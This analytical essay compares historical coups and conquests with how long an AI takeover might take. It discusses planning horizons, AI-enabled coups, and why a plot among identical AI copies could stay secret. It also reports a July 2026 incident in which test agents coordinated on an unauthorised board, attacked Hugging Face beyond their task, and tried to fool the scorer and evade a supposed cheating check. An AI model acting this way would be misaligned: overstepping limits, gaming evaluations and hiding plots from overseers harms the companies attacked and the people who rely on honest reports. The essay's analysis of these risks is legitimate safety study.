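The estimate is definite, but it treats the total work in a project as the length of a single task. Digging Cortés's canal, for example, took over 400,000 days of labour, or 1,600 working years at 250 days a year. Nobody had to plan even one year ahead, because the diggers could work side by side and the whole boat-building project took about seven months.

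A catastrophe that took centuries of labour could likewise consist of many short tasks. Choosing those tasks and fitting them together may still be very hard, but the total labour doesn't show how hard. The true requirement could therefore be above or below 2,000 hours, so that figure shouldn't be treated as a lower limit. METR's time horizon is also the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, so an AI would sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon.

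### What would a limit on planning have prevented?

We can also ask which of these seizures would still have been possible if nobody could plan more than a certain time ahead. The answers are rough because they rely on the known lead times.

If they could plan only one day ahead, almost none of the people in these cases would have got started. Hitler could still have used the Reichstag fire, since his government had its decree within a day. But a coup that takes 17 hours to carry out typically takes four or five months to prepare, so short execution times are not evidence that a very short plan is enough. Recruiting an officer in the first month makes sense only if the plotter is already planning for the fourth or fifth.

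A one-month limit on plan length would have allowed the last stage of the October Revolution, from the Central Committee's vote onwards, and the Nazis' occupation of the union offices, which they planned about two weeks ahead. It would have ruled out most of the coups, though perhaps not the Soviet one of 1991.

With a six-month limit on plan length, the typical coup becomes possible, as does every stage of Hitler's takeover with a known lead time. Cortés could still have won his allies and entered Tenochtitlan, but he could not have planned the brigantines. With a one-year limit, only the second election on a staggered board and some of the founders' longer campaigns remain impossible.

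The best guess from these cases is a planning horizon of a few weeks to about seven months, for an agent that starts with advantages like those of the people who seized power. An AI with a one-year horizon could plan at least as far ahead as almost everyone in the table except the founders of states. A takeover that lasted 30 months or 30 years doesn't justify a longer estimate unless an early step made sense only because of a much later one.

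A limit on planning also has to apply to everyone who could plan. The 500 soldiers who overthrew Nkrumah did not need to think past the next morning, because a handful of officers had already planned the coup.

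## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

The people who seized power in these cases took one country, region or company at a time, and mostly relied on other people's help. An AI's position would differ in several ways, some of which would make a takeover slower than these cases suggest, and others faster.

| Difference | Effect on the time an AI would need | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
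| History favours famous successes | Longer than the record suggests | How many plots ended before anyone acted openly |
| A coup takes over a working state | Longer | How much of the state's work people have already automated |
| The target is the whole world | Longer | Whether other countries could resist after the first one fell |
| Many copies of one system could cooperate | Shorter preparation | Whether the copies share a goal, and whether anyone reads their messages |
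| An AI has no accepted claim to rule | Longer | Whether it needs people to obey it |
| Nobody has fought off an AI takeover before | Shorter | How much defenders learn from smaller incidents |

### What does the record leave out?

Abandoned plots leave even less trace than failed ones, so recorded cases make seizing power look easier than it is. Just under half of recorded coup attempts succeed, but if two plots ended early for every one that became an attempt, only about one plot in six would succeed. An AI might accept those odds if it could drop a plot unnoticed and start another.

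The missing plots also distort estimates of preparation time. Suppose 100 plots need ten weeks of preparation and another 100 need a year, and each has a 2 per cent risk of discovery every week. About 82 of the quick plots and 35 of the slow ones would reach an open attempt. A historian who counted only attempts would conclude that 70 per cent of plots were quick, when only half were. The coups timed here typically took four or five months to prepare, which may therefore be less than plotters usually need.

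Counting only successful takeovers matters much less for the shortest times, and the argument about planning depends mainly on those. The Greek colonels would still have seized power in about five hours even if a hundred other groups had failed, though an AI could not count on the same luck.

### Would an AI inherit a working state?

A coup changes who gives the orders, and most of the people who carry them out stay in their jobs. Pinochet, for example, did not have to recruit new tax collectors or power-station engineers. An AI would have to keep such workers in their jobs or replace them.

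Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. An AI that relied on human workers would face the same risk, so it might take a long time to consolidate power.

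Sufficiently advanced AI could remove that dependence. The three researchers describe leaders replacing staff with AI systems loyal only to them, or building AI systems with secret loyalties. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that once AI has replaced officials, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order. The three researchers mostly worry about a person using AI to seize power, which this report counts as a human takeover, but an AI acting for itself would need the same work done.

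The 2025 report assumes AI far more capable than any that existed at the time, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. But a low running cost doesn't mean anyone could build millions of robots quickly. If an AI had to organise that production itself, its preparations could take much longer than those for any coup.

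An AI might not have to automate the state before taking it over, because armies and ministries may automate their work for their own reasons, such as keeping up with a rival country. The AI could then take over the automated state much as Pinochet took over an army that others had built. The automation might take a decade, but none of that time would count as preparation for a takeover. An AI's position becomes more like a coup leader's as people hand over more work in advance.

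Filan objected that a coup would be harder to carry out with AI systems that differed from one another as much as people do. Davidson replied that 10 per cent of them being secretly loyal to the plotter could be enough, provided the rest did nothing in a crisis. Filan accepted this, and it fits the 1966 coup in Ghana, where 5 per cent of the soldiers were enough. But human soldiers often stand aside because they fear backing the loser. Military AI systems need not have that fear, and their developers could train them to resist an illegal seizure of power.

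Forethought recommends rules of this kind, and recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. One reader of the report went further and asked why developers should ever build an AI that simply does what it is told. An AI with some idea of its proper purpose might refuse to help with a coup, as many human soldiers would. Training AI this way would restore part of the check that human soldiers provide, but only if the training worked.

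A human coup could also do much of the preparation for an AI takeover. The report warns that a plotter might unknowingly rely on AI systems that were only pretending to be loyal. The coup might then succeed only until those systems took power themselves. Papen similarly thought he could control Hitler after helping to make him chancellor. One reader thought that AI systems that seized a country for someone and then handed it over were probably loyal. Another replied that they might keep using the new ruler until they no longer needed one.

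### How much harder is the whole world?

Other governments usually end up dealing with a coup leader who holds the capital, which brings the new regime trade and loans and discourages resistance at home. Foreign governments can also undo a coup, as Nigeria did in Sierra Leone. After a takeover of the whole world, there would be no outside power to recognise the new ruler or to intervene, so a completed takeover might be much harder to reverse than a coup.

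The hardest part of an AI takeover would be completing it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If an AI had to gain control of each one separately, with an 80 per cent chance each time, its overall chance would be about 13 per cent. Its chance would be much higher if the same method worked on all nine, for instance because their armed forces relied on similar software. But if it moved against them one at a time, the other eight would be on guard after its first success and might combine against it.

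Forethought suggests that whoever took over the leading country in AI could then control the rest of the world, because very rapid AI progress could give that country extreme dominance over all the others. The leading country is now the United States, and in future it could possibly be China.

This is plausible if the lead is large and lasts long enough to use. A lead also helped Qin, but its rivals had no weapons that could destroy its cities within hours. A nuclear-armed government that expected to lose could still wreck the power stations and chip factories that an AI needed. None of the seizures timed here had to overcome such a threat or covered the whole world, so they don't indicate how many months or years to add.

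### Could copies of an AI skip the recruiting?

Coup plotters spent most of their preparation recruiting and persuading people. Copies of an AI might need to do very little of either, and there could be a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could defeat humanity through their numbers.

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, reserves included, and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy more computers. They might therefore be able to defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people.

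Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems coordinate with one another against humans, and leaves the question of why they would do so for later posts. He relies on the same assumption to answer the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and would keep one another in check. He replies that if the AI systems take each other's side, what matters is their total strength against that of humans. That is true, but systems built by rival companies might not. If most of them helped their owners, having many AI systems would favour the defence.

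A plot among copies of one AI could also be easier to keep secret than a plot among people. If each of 700 human recruits had an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing a plot, it would have about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of staying secret. Suppose instead that the recruits are 700 copies of an AI system that all behave alike, and that there is a 2 per cent chance that the system is the sort that reports plots. Either all 700 report the plot or none does, so it has a 98 per cent chance of staying secret. The drawback for the AI is that its copies would share any weakness.

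#### The July 2026 incident

AI agents have already cooperated on a large scale without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

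The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, not to take over. Many of them had impossible tasks, and their goal was to trick the scorer into passing them anyway.

Officers in a coup tend to wait until they can see who is winning, but these agents joined quickly, which matters for timing. Agents began trying to get access to Hugging Face's private data on 10 July, and by the following afternoon roughly 700 were taking part in the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand and found that over 90 per cent joined quickly. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group. Some also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

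The 90 per cent figure covers only the agents that used the board, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Those 1,200 had already joined an unauthorised group, and many shared a problem that gave them a reason to cooperate. Their enthusiasm probably overstates support among all the agents, much as a poll of Bolshevik party members would have overstated Russian support for the October rising. The 1,200 were not all copies of one model, and they did not all agree. *Brief independent investigation*, in a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

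The agents also shared a mistake. They had found a way to work out the correct answers within hours, but they believed, from a research paper about the test, that the scorer would read their logs and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this supposed check, and they had not found a general way to do it by the end of the period METR studied.

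The agents were also easy to interrupt. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including all of the attack's main coordinators that METR had identified. METR does not know why. Human conspiracies seldom lose all their leaders at once unless the police arrest them.

Unlike human plotters, who avoid leaving written records, these agents left a huge one that included their own reasoning. That should make such groups easier to catch, but only if somebody reads the record. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. METR's investigators had six days on site and used often unreliable AI tools for much of the reading, so they may have missed things too.

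Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in a separate essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks and found it useful to communicate and hide information.

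Cotra's percentage is an impression, and she says the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky. The commenter may be right about the agents' motives, but they still recruited one another in hours, and that speed is what matters for the historical comparison. If AI agents already share a goal, months of recruitment could shrink to a day or two. Agents with different goals might need much longer, and quick recruitment would not shorten the time it takes to build factories or the wait for a president to die.

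### Who would obey an AI?

Most people who seized power could claim a right to be obeyed. Hitler was the lawful chancellor, the Bolsheviks claimed to act for the soviets, and a corporate bidder can cite the shares it owns. Even a weak claim helps, because it gives officials an excuse to keep working.

Davidson described to Filan a tactic from Singh's book on coups. The leader calls the senior commanders together and announces that they have all agreed to the coup. Nobody objects, and each commander takes the others' silence as a sign that they support it. The tactic depends on who makes the announcement. A general can plausibly claim the army's support, but an AI that made the same claim would probably cause alarm. It would need a human to speak for it, so it would still have to do some of the recruiting that using copies of itself would otherwise avoid.

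An AI that people already depended on, like the one Yampolskiy imagines, might never need to announce a takeover. It could go on issuing instructions, and people might never have to decide whether to accept a new ruler. An AI's lack of a claim to rule would therefore delay an open seizure of power more than a gradual one.

Defenders have had little practice against AI takeover, so they might be as unprepared for the first serious attempt as Moctezuma was for Cortés. Governments, by contrast, have seen hundreds of coups, and in established democracies soldiers expect one another to stay loyal, which makes a coup very hard to start. Companies adopted poison pills in the 1980s after facing hostile bids.

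Defenders can learn from the July incident, but Cotra worries that it could be the last clear warning, because future groups of agents may hide better. Karnofsky also expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, since people in revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together. An AI would also be inexperienced, because it could read about past coups but would have no successful AI takeover to copy.

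### Are historical analogies worth using?

There are so many differences that the historical cases may not be evidence about AI at all. The economist James Miller thinks precedents still matter because people too easily dismiss a danger that has never occurred. His catalogue, *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), lists thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong and matches each with cases where something similar has already done serious harm.

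Some less familiar takeovers are closer to the problems discussed here than those of Cortés, Pizarro and the Bolsheviks. In 1644 a general of China's Ming dynasty let Manchu forces through the Great Wall to help him defeat a rebellion, and they took the capital and founded their own dynasty. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up collecting taxes and running an army across much of India. Both cases suggest how people might give an outsider a useful role and later be unable to remove it.

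Miller chose cases in which harm followed, so his list can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. He also simplifies, describing Cortés's side as a "tiny coalition" although it had more than 150,000 people by the end of the siege. Miller says he wrote the essay with extensive help from AI. If AI can quickly find a precedent for almost any claim, a long list of precedents is weaker evidence than it used to be.

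In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collects "reference classes", groups of past events that the arrival of very advanced AI might belong to, and estimates how often the events in each ended badly. His classes include the rise of newly dominant species, threatening inventions and defective products, but not coups or conquests. Depending on how he combines them, he estimates a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AI causes human extinction by 2070. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control range from 5 to 60 per cent.

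Those ranges show how much depends on judgement. For the share of other species' resources that a newly dominant species captures, the ordinary weighted average of his figures is about 6 per cent. The geometric mean, another standard average, is 0.014 per cent, more than 400 times smaller. He calls the exercise rough and asks readers not to treat it as definitive.

Critics say that such arguments turn into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps going back to its favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff answers that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that it helps to know which ones a conclusion relies on. In his data, for instance, the strongest reason to worry comes from what humans did to other animals. Yudkowsky has complained that people use reference classes to end discussion, and Freitas-Groff agrees that they should only be a starting point.

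Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution* observes that commentators instinctively reach for historical parallels in uncertain times. That is a reason to be suspicious of any parallel that comes to mind easily, such as Cortés's conquest of Mexico, though the parallel may still be sound. People who refuse to compare AI with anything still need some other basis for their expectations.

Coups typically took four or five months to prepare, largely because plotters had to recruit people who might betray them. This cause is more useful for the comparison than the number of months, which alone is little guide to how long an AI would need, because researchers can check whether AI agents have the same problem.
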